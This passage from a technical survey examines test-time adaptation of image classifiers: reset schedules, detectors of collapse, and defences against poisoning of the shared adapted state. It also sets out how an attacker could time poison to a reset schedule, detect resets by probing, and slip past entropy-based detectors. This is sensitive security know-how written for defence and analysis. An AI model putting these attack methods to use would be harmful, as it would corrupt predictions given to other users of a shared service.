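The last column comes from a simple formula. Suppose each reset costs a fixed total of A accuracy points, added up over the batches the model needs to catch up, and drift then lowers accuracy by b points per batch. With P as the accuracy the model would have without either cost, the average over a window of N batches is

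average accuracy ≈ P − A/N − bN/2

and the best interval is N = √(2A/b). Setting P = 47.6, A = 680 and b = 0.0008 reproduces the measurements to within 0.4 points and puts the best interval at about 1,300 batches. Three fitted numbers will match six measurements fairly easily, so the fit is weak evidence for the formula. It does show why the peak is so flat. Halving or doubling the best interval costs only about 0.3 points, while resetting ten times too often costs more than 4.

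### Resetting when collapse approaches

A fixed schedule resets the model regardless of its state. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* compared RDumb's accuracy on the hard streams over the ten batches before each reset with its accuracy over the ten after. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by an average of 11.6 points, and the others raised it by an average of 4.3. After a harmful reset, the model took an average of 214 batches to recover, about a fifth of the window.

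The paper's own method, ASR (adaptive and selective reset), waits for a warning sign. Press and colleagues had looked at one candidate, the size of the adapted weights, but the weights grew sharply only after accuracy had already collapsed. ASR watches whether predictions are crowding into a few classes. For each batch, it averages the raw class scores over the images, converts the averages into probabilities p(c), and computes

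C = Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over the classes c

C is entropy with the sign reversed. With 1,000 classes, it ranges from −6.91, when the probabilities are spread evenly, to 0, when they all fall on one class. ASR resets the model as soon as C rises above a threshold. After each reset, the threshold starts at −6.21, the value of C for an even spread over 500 classes, and then follows a moving average of recent values of C. On the hard streams, higher C went with lower accuracy (correlation magnitude 0.88).

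Averaging the scores before computing the probabilities was essential. A version that averaged the probabilities instead scored 0.69% on the hard streams. The paper's explanation is that the most confident predictions drive collapse, and averaging probabilities dilutes those predictions.

ASR also chooses which layers to reset. Damage from wrong labels tends to begin near the output, so it starts there and works backwards:

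share of layers reset = 0.5 + 20 × (C − threshold), up to 1

ASR resets the last 70% of the layers if C exceeds the threshold by 0.01, and all of them if the excess is 0.025 or more. Most of the gain over full resets comes from sparing the early layers. Accuracy averaged over the three difficulty levels was 35.4% when every reset covered all the layers, 37.9% when every reset covered the last half, and 38.3% with the variable share. ASR also pulls important parameters back towards averages it recorded before earlier resets.

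How much a reset policy helps depends on the adaptation method it is applied to. Averaged over all 27 streams, ETA's accuracy was 20.9% without resets, 32.9% with RDumb's fixed schedule and 36.7% with ASR. ROID, which already mixes the starting parameters back in, scored 34.3%, 35.1% and 38.8%. The fixed schedule slightly lowered ROID's accuracy on the easy and medium streams. It also lowered it from 16.5% to 16.0% on a hard stream where each corruption lasted a random length of time. ASR scored 21.6% there.

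### Does a short interval do harm?

The paper compared ASR with fixed intervals, using ROID as the underlying method:

| Reset policy | Images per window | Resets per stream | Easy | Medium | Hard | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 1,000 | 64,000 | 117 | 15.96% | 5.91% | 1.10% | 7.66% |
| Every 10,000 | 640,000 | 11 | 49.88% | 39.69% | 15.75% | 35.11% |
| Every 20,000 | 1.28 million | 5 | 49.83% | 40.58% | 17.16% | 35.86% |
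| Every 50,000 | 3.2 million | 2 | 49.90% | 40.16% | 14.26% | 34.77% |
| ASR | varies | varies | 51.19% | 42.42% | 21.36% | 38.32% |

The original table gives no unit for the intervals, but the paper counts them in batches of 64 elsewhere. Its best fixed interval, 20,000, is therefore almost certainly 20,000 batches, or 1.28 million images. Each figure appears to come from a single stream, so the differences of about a point among the three longer intervals are hard to interpret.

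Frequent resets alone cannot explain the 7.66% in the first row. On the same streams, ROID with plain full resets every 1,000 batches scored 34.46%, slightly more than ROID with no resets (33.91%). The fixed-interval rows keep ASR's other parts, including its partial resets and its pull towards recorded averages, and something in that combination failed when resets were frequent. One possibility is that each partial reset joins heavily adapted early layers to fresh later ones, and that this mismatch does more damage the more often it happens. The experiments do not isolate the cause.

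Prompt tuning worked with far shorter intervals. With *TAPT*, every interval from 1 to 32 images came within two points of the best result on ImageNet, because a freshly reset model, with its pre-trained prompts, was already close to its best. Based on the accuracy at each position after a reset, TAPT lost a total of about 5 points while catching up, summed over single images. The corresponding total for RDumb is 680 × 64, or about 43,500, roughly 8,000 times as much. RDumb starts each window from a frozen network that may be wrong on most images, and it needs hundreds of small steps to improve, each on a batch of more than 32 images.

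### Other triggers

Two more papers from early 2026 reset the model in response to a trigger instead of on a schedule. *Adaptive and Balanced Re-initialization for Long-timescale Continual Test-time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) counts label flips, which occur when the latest update changes the class the model assigns to an image. When flips start rising quickly from their lowest level, the method moves the parameters at least halfway back to their starting values. Its accuracy averaged 40.2% over five benchmarks, compared with 37.9% for RDumb. The largest gain was on the medium CCC streams (43.7% against 38.9%). The paper also tested resetting another method, RPL, at four arbitrary times, and none of these resets did better over the long run than never resetting.

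*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) tracks the mean and standard deviation of the model's entropy and resets the model when a new value lies more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. On medium CCC streams of a million images, it scored 44.2% and RDumb scored 41.6%. Its lead was largest when the corruptions changed fastest, at 43.1% against RDumb's 37.4%, and was half a point on the slowest streams.

Results differ on how much of the model to restore. Mishra found that full resets did about 2.5 points better than blending the adapted parameters with the starting ones, while ASR did better by not resetting the early layers. Both results may be right, because the partial resets and the underlying methods were different.

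### EBaR and single-input streams

These methods all need batches of more than one image. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* reports that every continual method has an accuracy of about 0.1% with one image per batch, which is chance level on ImageNet. *EBaR* (Ma and Qiao, 2025) is designed for streams that deliver one image at a time. It classifies each image on arrival and stores it in one of two buffers, according to how uncertain the prediction was. The model updates its normalisation layers whenever it has collected two low-uncertainty images or eight high-uncertainty images.

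Each parameter has its own reset clock. With every image, the clock advances by

1 + 100 × |new value − old value| / (|new value| + |old value|)

and EBaR resets the parameter when its clock reaches 8,000. A parameter that never moves comes up for reset after 8,000 images. If a parameter's changes add an average of 1 to the clock per image, its turn comes after 4,000. The parameters that move most therefore return soonest.

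Ma and Qiao call the reset elastic because it can keep part of the adapted value, but at their default settings it keeps at most 1%. Each parameter is therefore almost fully reset, though at a different time from the others. Ma and Qiao tested clock limits from 100 to 32,000. The model lost useful adaptation when the limit was low and the clock ran fast, and it forgot what it had learned in training when the limit was high and the clock ran slowly.

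On the most severe ImageNet-C images, ETA with a moving window of 32 images scored 39.6%. Adding elastic resets raised this to 44.3%, using the two buffers instead raised it to 45.2%, and the full method reached 47.6%. RDumb with the same moving window scored 40.3%. The two tuned reset intervals are closer when counted in updates instead of images. About 56% of the images went into the larger buffer, so the 8,000-image interval contains roughly 2,300 updates, compared with 1,000 for RDumb.

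EBaR does not isolate users even though it takes one image at a time, because its buffers mix different people's images and its parameters carry over from one image to the next. Its resets are also staggered, so the whole model never returns to its starting state at once. A poisoned image can alter one parameter, which then influences updates to another that EBaR has just reset.

### How many predictions are exposed?

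Apart from TAPT's developers, who recommended N = 1 because of the risk of poisoning, the researchers above chose their reset policies for accuracy alone. To see what an interval means for security, suppose a random share q of the inputs is poisoned and the model handles one input at a time, with a full reset after every N. Call a prediction exposed if at least one earlier input in its window was poisoned. For the k-th input, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − q)^(k−1). Averaged over the window, it is

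exposure = 1 − (1 − (1 − q)^N) / (Nq)

If 1% of inputs are poisoned and the model is reset every N inputs, exposure is 0 for N = 1, 3.4% for N = 8, 14.1% for N = 32 and about 90% for N = 1,000.

If carrying the state forward raises accuracy by g points on average and poison lowers accuracy by an average of L points on exposed predictions, carrying the state forward improves overall accuracy when g is greater than exposure × L. The table applies this comparison to TAPT's gains on ImageNet, with 1% of inputs poisoned. Its last column gives the break-even value of L for lengthening the reset interval from the one in the row above.

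| Interval N | Exposed predictions | Gain over N = 1 | Break-even loss L | Break-even for the last lengthening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.28 points | 56 points | 56 points |
| 4 | 1.5% | 0.77 points | 52 points | 49 points |
| 8 | 3.4% | 1.22 points | 36 points | 23 points |
| 16 | 7.2% | 1.57 points | 22 points | 9 points |
| 32 | 14.1% | 1.70 points | 12 points | 2 points |

At N = 32, carrying the prompts forward is worthwhile only if exposed predictions lose less than about 12 points on average. The last column gives a stricter limit. Going from 16 to 32 adds 0.13 points of accuracy and nearly doubles exposure, so the increase is worthwhile only if the loss stays below about 2 points. An operator who wants some of the gain would do better with N = 8, which gives 72% of the gain at N = 32 with a quarter of the exposure.

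The share of poisoned inputs matters as much as the interval. If 10% of inputs are poisoned, exposure at N = 32 is 70% and the break-even loss falls to 2.4 points. Below about 0.2%, carrying adaptation forward improves accuracy on average even if every exposed prediction is wrong, because too few predictions are exposed to cancel the gain. But this average is of little use for judging the risk from an attacker who wants one particular prediction to fail.

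The calculation assumes that the 1.7-point gain carries over to the operator's own stream. That is doubtful because on the ten datasets other than ImageNet, TAPT was less accurate at N = 32 than at N = 1 even without a poisoner.

Exposure may also do little harm, because most exposed predictions at N = 32 follow a single poisoned image, which may barely change the prompts. Other methods have lost both less and more than 12 points to poisoning. In Su and colleagues' experiments, SAR lost 1 point and TENT lost 18.5 with a 10% share of poison, while in Cong and colleagues' experiments DUA lost 34 points after ten poisoned images. Nobody has measured the loss for TAPT.

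For methods like RDumb, no reset interval gives both good accuracy and low exposure to poisoning. With 1% of inputs poisoned, a window of 64,000 images exposes 99.8% of predictions. Cutting the window to 8,000 images lowers accuracy on the tuning stream by 4.6 points and still exposes 98.8%. Even if only one input in 10,000 is poisoned, the 64,000-image window exposes 84%. RDumb's resets therefore limit how long the damage lasts, but not how many predictions are exposed to it. On a service that receives a million images a day, poison sent at the start of a window could affect answers for about an hour and a half, or for nearly 31 hours at ASR's best fixed interval.

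RDumb also has more accuracy to lose. It averaged 37.9% over its five benchmarks, compared with 28.9% for a model that re-measures its statistics on each batch and carries nothing forward. Even with almost every prediction exposed to poisoning, carrying the state gives higher accuracy as long as poisoning lowers RDumb's average by less than about 9 points.

### Timing an attack to the schedule

The exposure formula assumes that poisoned inputs arrive at random. On a fixed schedule, a poisoned input sent at a random position in a 32-image window affects 15.5 later inputs on average. An attacker who knows when the window starts can send the poisoned input first and affect all 31. If the attacker still controls 1% of traffic, this timing raises exposure from 14.1% to 31% and lowers the break-even loss for TAPT from about 12 points to 5.5.

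With a method such as DUA, inputs change the model most easily just after a full reset, so poisoned inputs that arrive then have the strongest effect and the most time to influence predictions before the next reset.

The attacker needs to know when the resets happen. This is easy if they happen at a fixed time of day. If they happen after a fixed number of inputs, the attacker cannot count other users' inputs, but can send the same picture repeatedly and watch the returned probabilities. When the probabilities jump back to the starting model's values, a reset has just happened. Returning only the label would make resets harder to detect.

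Resetting every 32 inputs and hiding where each window between resets begins protects against poisoning better than resetting at random, as long as the attacker cannot find out by probing. If the operator resets after each input with a probability of 1 in 32, nobody can predict the next reset, but a poisoned input still affects 31 later inputs on average, as many as a perfectly timed one does on the fixed schedule. The average is this high because some windows are very long, and a random input is more likely to fall in a long window than a short one.

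### Can an attacker fool the detectors?

Detectors such as ASR's were built for natural drift, and none of the papers reports testing one against an attacker. Mishra lists adversarial perturbations among the conditions in which entropy and similar signals may become unreliable.

An attacker could try to do damage without setting off the detector. ASR measures how much predictions crowd into a few classes, but an attack that changes the answer for one chosen image hardly affects the average over a batch. Neither of Su and colleagues' two kinds of poison pushes the model towards a single wrong class, so neither needs to cause this crowding. Mishra's trigger compares each entropy value with a running mean, so an attacker who changes the entropy slowly enough would shift the mean too, and the difference might never reach the threshold of 2.5 standard deviations.

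An attacker could also trigger resets in ASR on purpose by sending many images that the model confidently assigns to one class, which would raise C. The paper argues that false alarms of this kind do little harm. In its test, lowering the threshold to allow more false resets raised accuracy, since each one interrupted a biased update. Stretching the spread of scores within a batch more than fifteenfold changed accuracy by less than a point. However, the experimenters did not choose the scores to mislead the detector, and a few images with very large scores can dominate an average of raw scores.

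Forced resets could still lower accuracy for the other users. After a reset that lowers accuracy, ASR takes an average of 32 batches to recover, so an attacker who triggered one every 32 batches could keep the model from ever recovering. The attacker would also know when each new window begins. A full reset limits the damage, because it only returns the model to its starting state. ASR's partial resets don't guarantee this limit, because they can leave poisoned early layers in place, and averages recorded before earlier resets may pull the newly reset layers back towards poisoned values.

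## What else limits the damage an accumulated state can carry?

A reset limits how long a bad update lasts, while other measures limit the harm it does in the meantime. Examples include skipping updates on some inputs and pulling the state back towards its starting values. CoTTA and ROID, which poisoning barely affected in Su and colleagues' CIFAR experiments, each combine several of these measures.

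### Choosing which inputs may update the state

EATA, the version of TENT that filters its inputs and penalises forgetting, gives each image x a weight in the entropy loss:

weight(x) = exp(E₀ − H(x)) if H(x) < E₀, and 0 otherwise

H(x) is the entropy of the model's prediction, and the threshold E₀ is 40% of the maximum entropy, or 0.92 for ten classes. An image just under the threshold has a weight of 1, and one whose prediction has almost no entropy has a weight of 2.5. EATA also skips images whose predicted probabilities closely resemble a running average of earlier predictions, so that a long run of similar images does not keep updating the model in the same direction.

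A filter controls which inputs can update the state but not how far each one moves it, so an attacker only needs inputs that pass the filter. *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) counted how many malicious images passed the entropy filter in ETA (EATA without its penalty) and the confidence filter in SoTTA. Malicious images made up 20% of each batch before filtering and still made up at least 15% afterwards, because most had low entropy.

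### How much one update counts

CoTTA limits the effect of each update by keeping two copies of the network. The student learns by gradient descent. The teacher answers the users and supplies the labels the student learns from. For each batch, CoTTA does the following:

student: one gradient step to lower −Σ q(c) log p(c), summed over the classes c

teacher: θ′ ← 0.999 θ′ + 0.001 θ

restoration: θ ← M × θ(0) + (1 − M) × θ

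q and p are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, θ′ and θ are their weights, and θ(0) is the starting state. M has one entry per weight, redrawn for each batch as 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, so about 1% of the student's weights return to their starting values after each batch. If the starting network has low confidence in its prediction for an image, the teacher averages its predictions over 32 altered copies of that image.

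Suppose one poisoned batch shifts each of the student's weights by 1 unit, and later batches neither add to the shift nor correct it. Restoration removes half of the shift within 69 batches. The teacher moves only a thousandth of the way toward the student after each batch, so its shift peaks at about 0.08 units, around 250 batches after the poisoned one. It is still about 0.04 units after 1,000 batches. Averaging therefore makes the damage much smaller but longer-lasting.

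If every batch is poisoned and each shifts the student by another unit, restoration limits the student's average shift to about 99 units. At that point, resetting 1% of the weights to their original values cancels the shift from each new batch. With averaging but no restoration, the student's shift would keep growing, and the teacher would follow about 1,000 batches behind.

Wang, Fink and colleagues added CoTTA's parts one at a time on CIFAR-10-C. The average error was 20.7% for TENT without resets, 18.3% with the averaged teacher, 17.4% with altered copies as well, and 16.2% once restoration was also added. Restoration did not reduce the error on the second and third corruptions in the stream, but it cut the error on the twelfth from 13.6% to 10.6%, as expected from a measure against drift. In the repeated driving test where TENT's score fell, CoTTA's score on fog was 70.9% in the first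 round and 70.8% in the tenth.

### Averaging over longer streams

*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* describes the averaged teacher as a source of stable labels. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, found that this stability does not last. After n updates, the starting weights make up 0.999ⁿ of the teacher, which is 37% after 1,000 updates and 1% after 4,600. The rest comes from past students, which were trained on the teacher's labels, including its mistakes.

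To isolate the effect, they ran CoTTA's loss with the averaged teacher but without restoration. Accuracy was 27.3% on one pass through ImageNet-C, but it averaged 7.9% over 20 passes, below the frozen network's 18.0%. When they froze the teacher at the starting state and used the student's predictions as the output, the 20-pass average was 31.3%. The student can still learn from a frozen teacher because the two receive different versions of each image.

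The table shows accuracy for complete methods on long streams without an attacker, in batches of 64 images. The first two streams repeat the usual sequence of corruptions 20 times.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 56.5% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Statistics re-measured on each batch | 79.1% | 31.4% | 27.3% |
| CoTTA | 56.0% | 52.8% | 8.3% |
| CoTTA with a frozen teacher | 68.3% | 35.4% | 26.3% |
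| EATA | 61.6% | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| RDumb (full resets) | 81.1% | 41.7% | 37.0% |

Although CoTTA restored 1% of its student's weights at every step, it was less accurate than the frozen network on two of the three streams. On the third, repeated ImageNet-C, it had the highest accuracy of any method. Limiting drift evidently doesn't guarantee accuracy if the model can go wrong before it reaches the limit. CoTTA also depended heavily on batch size, and its accuracy on repeated ImageNet-C was 3.8% with ten images per batch.

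Freezing the teacher kept CoTTA from failing on the CCC stream but lowered its accuracy by 17 points on ImageNet-C, where it had been adapting well. Sójka and colleagues also tried updating the teacher more slowly, by raising the averaging coefficient from 0.999 to 0.9999. This did better than the frozen teacher over 20 passes but much worse over 100, so the better setting depends on the length of the stream.

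### Penalising distance from the starting state

EATA pulls every adapted parameter back towards its starting value by adding a penalty to the weighted entropy:

loss = weighted entropy + λ Σ ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ(0))², summed over the adapted parameters i

The importance ωᵢ is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to parameter i, measured on a small set of ordinary unlabelled images with the network's own predictions as labels. Changing a parameter with a high ωᵢ would quickly alter the network's predictions on ordinary images, so the penalty for changing it is larger. The constant λ sets the penalty's overall strength.

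The penalty's pull on a parameter grows with the parameter's distance from its original value. If the inputs push a parameter by 1 unit per update and the penalty draws it back by 2% of that distance, it settles 50 units away, where the push and the pull are equal. Sending more of the same inputs then moves it no further, so an attacker has to push harder. However, the penalty pulls only weakly on parameters that matter little for ordinary images, and an attacker might exploit these to damage answers on foggy images.

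EATA kept adapting usefully on the long CCC streams where ETA collapsed, which is good evidence that the penalty works on natural shift. The penalty was less effective against Su and colleagues' confident poison, which raised EATA's error above the frozen network's.

### Four defences against the same poison

Su and colleagues tested these measures by adding them to plain entropy minimisation on CIFAR-10-C, with poison again making up half of the stream. The table gives the error on the benign half. The error was 43.81% for the frozen network and 19.72% for entropy minimisation without an attack.

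| Added to entropy minimisation | Confident poison | Uncertain poison |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.07% | 73.86% |
| Filtering | 46.24% | 35.86% |
| Filtering and augmentation | 24.01% | 20.05% |
| Filtering, augmentation and averaging | 20.22% | 19.76% |
| Restoration alone | 29.68% | 50.68% |
| All four | 20.41% | 20.30% |

The filter accepted an image only if the entropy of the model's prediction was below 5% of the maximum, which for ten classes means a probability of about 98% for the leading class. This halved the error from poison that the model was uncertain about but did much less against poison that it classified confidently. Restoration instead removes part of the change each input makes to the model, regardless of what the input looks like.

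Augmentation, which trains the model to give an image and its altered copies the same answer, made the largest difference against confident poison. Su and colleagues suggest that the alterations push a poisoned image in a less harmful direction. They added filtering, then augmentation, then averaging, so the table does not show what augmentation or averaging would do alone.

With filtering, augmentation and averaging all in use, error under attack was about the same as TENT's with no attacker. Two features of the test made that result look better than it otherwise would. The attacker did not design the poison to survive augmentation, which Nguyen and Nguyen did with some success against CoTTA. The stream was also fairly short. One pass through CIFAR-10-C is 150,000 images, or 750 updates at 200 images per batch, after which the starting weights would still make up 47% of an averaged teacher.

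### A median for the shared batch

All four measures act on what the model learns from an input. An attacker whose images share a batch with other people's can also distort the normalisation statistics directly, and Park and colleagues designed MedBN to limit this. It replaces the mean of each channel with the median m, the middle value, and measures the spread around that:

m = median of the values z, and ρ² = mean of (z − m)²

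Take a batch with seven benign images, whose values in some channel are 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 7, and two malicious ones with the value 25. The malicious images drag the mean from 5 to 9.4, while the median stays at 5. If their values were 1,000 instead, the mean would be 226 and the median would still be 5. The normalised values of three of the benign images come out as follows:

| Image's value | Benign images only | Malicious included, mean | Malicious included, median |
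|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.67 | −0.77 | −0.21 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.53 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.67 | −0.29 | 0.21 |

With the mean, every benign image's signal ends up negative. Many networks set negative signals to zero in the next layer, which would erase the differences between these images. The median keeps the signals on the correct side of zero but still shrinks them about eightfold, because the two outliers inflate the spread under either rule. Park and colleagues also tried a median for the spread. It defended strongly but substantially lowered ordinary accuracy, so they kept the mean for the spread.

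They also proved that the median stays within the range of the benign values as long as malicious images make up less than half the batch, whereas a single malicious image can move the mean by any amount. In the experiments, the attacker knew the network, the defence, and the other images and their labels. The results below are for TENT with batches of 200.

| Measure | Benchmark | Malicious images | Mean | Median |
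|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen image gets the attacker's label | CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 72.4% | 18.4% |
| | CIFAR-100-C | 40 | 79.3% | 4.2% |
| | ImageNet-C | 20 | 91.5% | 0.4% |
| Error on benign images | CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 28.1% | 20.3% |
| | CIFAR-100-C | 40 | 55.1% | 47.0% |
| | ImageNet-C | 20 | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Without an attack, the median raised the error only slightly. For a model that only re-measures its statistics, the increase was 0.3 points on CIFAR-10-C and 2.9 on ImageNet-C. The median gave less protection as the attacker's share of the images grew. When 80 of 200 images were malicious, attacks on that model succeeded 38% of the time with the median and 99% with the mean.

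The earlier batches in those tests were clean. When the attacker poisoned every batch from the start, TENT's error on CIFAR-10-C was 35.7% with the mean and 25.8% with the median, both higher than in the table. Accumulation explains only part of the increase, because error also rose for the model that carries nothing forward, by 4.3 points with the mean and 4.9 with the median. Subtracting those amounts leaves about 3 points of accumulated damage with the mean and less than 1 with the median.

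Rifat and colleagues' label-free attack, however, got past the median.

### Pooling predictions over altered copies

SAFER changes the predictions that the model learns from. Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, designed it as a wrapper around methods such as TENT. It makes four randomly altered copies of each image, each blurred or stripped of fine detail because adversarial changes often sit there. It scores the original and each copy by how well its features correlate, across the batch, with those of the other four versions. It then drops the lowest-scoring version and averages the remaining predictions in proportion to their scores.

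If the original picture scores 0.2 and its copies score 0.7, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.8, SAFER drops the original and gives the copies weights of 23%, 25%, 25% and 27%. It returns the pooled prediction to the user and also uses it in place of the original prediction in TENT's entropy loss. An altered picture that fools the network in only one of these versions therefore has little influence on the update.

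The main tests used PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The attacker prepared the attacked images on a different network, with a budget of 8/255. The table shows TENT's accuracy by the share of attacked images in the stream.

| Added to TENT | None attacked | Half attacked | All attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.35% | 53.08% | 27.83% |
| JPEG compression | 84.59% | 80.12% | 75.82% |
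| Plain average over the versions | 84.34% | 80.39% | 76.78% |
| SAFER | 84.55% | 80.75% | 79.83% |

Compressing every image as a JPEG gave most of the benefit. Scoring and dropping added 3 points over a plain average when the attacker had altered every image. These scores include the attacked images, so they mix ordinary evasion with damage to the carried state. MedBN gave no consistent gain in the same tests, which is unsurprising because the attacker altered at least half the images, each to fool the network on its own.

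SAFER failed against an attacker who knew about it. Its accuracy on the paintings had been 73% against the attack prepared on another network. When Koziak and Guo let the attacker average gradients over freshly altered copies, accuracy fell to 13–18% with one copy per step and 6–7% with eight. The scores also give users a new way to affect each other's results, because SAFER computes one set of weights for the whole batch. Someone who fills enough of a batch could influence which version SAFER drops for everyone else, though Koziak and Guo did not test this.

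### How far can an attacker drag an average?

The experiments above give no guarantees, but *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) proves some for a much simpler system that also learns from unchecked inputs. The system stores the average of past web requests as its centre and accepts a new request as normal if it lies within a radius r of that centre. Every accepted request then updates the centre, so an attacker who wants a malicious request accepted can send harmless ones just inside the radius to move the centre towards it.

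With n requests in memory, each of the attacker's requests moves the centre by r/n at most. If the system keeps all its history, n grows with every request and the steps shrink. Their sum after i requests is at most

distance moved, in radii ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

If the memory stays fixed at n, the steps do not shrink and the centre moves i/n radii. The fixed-memory rule Kloft and Laskov analysed is the running mean used earlier, with a weight of 1/n on each new input. For n = 1,000, an attacker who sends all the traffic needs this many requests:

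| Distance to move | All history kept | Fixed memory of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |

Other people's traffic changes the picture. Suppose the attacker sends a share ν of the requests to a system with fixed memory. On average, each request adds a push of ν/n radii, and the honest traffic pulls the centre back by (1 − ν)/n times its current distance D. The two balance at

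D = ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can expect to move the centre by 0.05 radii, and one with 20% by 0.25, however long the attack lasts. Kloft and Laskov calculated that on real web traffic an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the requests, depending on which of 20 known exploits they used. A simulated attack using the exploit that needed 15.2% failed with 14% of the requests and succeeded with 16%.

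A neural network's update has no fixed radius, so these numbers do not apply to TENT or CoTTA. The proof also assumes that legitimate inputs stay centred on the original average, which stops being true when fog shifts them.

### Fast and slow forgetting

For a running mean, the rate of forgetting determines how easily a run of poisoned inputs moves the state and how long the damage lasts. The table shows how many consecutive poisoned inputs move the centre by one radius, and how many unpoisoned inputs then undo 90% of the damage.

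| Weight of each new input | Poisoned inputs to move one radius | Honest inputs to undo 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 22 |
| 1% | 100 | 230 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,302 |

Slower forgetting lengthens the attack, the recovery and the adaptation to a natural shift in the same proportion. It helps against an attacker who can send only a few hundred inputs, since 100 of them move the slowest state by just a tenth of a radius, but not against one who steadily supplies 5% of the traffic, because the centre still ends up in the same place, only later.

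An operator therefore wants a memory longer than the largest burst an attacker could send but shorter than the time each natural shift lasts. Whether a reset adds anything depends on the length of that memory. A running mean that gives each new input a weight of 10% keeps less than 0.003% of its old content after 100 inputs, so resetting it every 1,000 inputs would make little difference. TENT's scale and shift parameters do not fade, so nearly all of the limit on the damage they carry comes from resetting.

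### Separate states and saved copies

An operator could also keep a separate adapted state for each user, which could still accumulate. As with a reset after every input, one person's inputs could not affect another's answers, provided the model never mixes users in a batch. Opening extra accounts would not help an attacker. People who share an account could still affect each other's answers.

Storing a separate state for each user is manageable for methods that adapt few parameters. ResNet-50 has about 53,000 scales and shifts, which take up 0.2 MB, so a million users would need roughly 200 GB. A separate CoTTA student and teacher for each user would bring the total to about 200 TB. The larger drawback is that each state adapts to less data. If someone sends four foggy pictures, the model has only those four to adapt to the fog, and the thousands that strangers sent on the same day no longer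 help. The poisoning experiments of Wu, Cong, Su, Rifat and their colleagues all used a single shared state, so the case for separate states rests on reasoning rather than measurements.

Saving copies of the state and rolling back to one after an attack would keep more of the useful adaptation than a full reset does. Kloft and Laskov built a form of this into their theory. If the share of honest requests that the system rejects passes a limit α, it reloads a safe state and stops updating for a while. This also covers a gap in the earlier result, which assumed that the system accepts every honest request even after the centre has moved. The bound on the centre's movement becomes

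(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With ν at 5% and α at 0.5%, that is 0.058 radii instead of 0.053. Their experiments measured how the false-alarm rate rises during an attack and how far the attack gets, but did not compare a system that rolls back with one that doesn't. The published poisoning tests on adapting image classifiers don't include this comparison either.

A classifier's operator would need another alarm, because nobody knows which answers are wrong. The operator could run a fixed set of labelled pictures through the adapted model every hour. With 200 pictures and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is 2.8 points, so the check would catch a collapse but miss Wu and colleagues' stealthy attack, which lowered other users' accuracy by about 2 points. A model that has adapted well to fog may also do worse on clear test pictures and set off a false alarm.

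The saved copy has to predate the poison, so the operator needs to keep several. If the alarm sounds three hours after an attack begins, the operator needs a copy more than three hours old, and a service that handles a million images a day will already have given about 125,000 answers from a poisoned state. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding incoming data back, for example for 24 hours, and checking it before the system learns from it. That would protect the state better than a rollback, but a model that learns about the morning's fog a day later loses most of the benefit of adapting.
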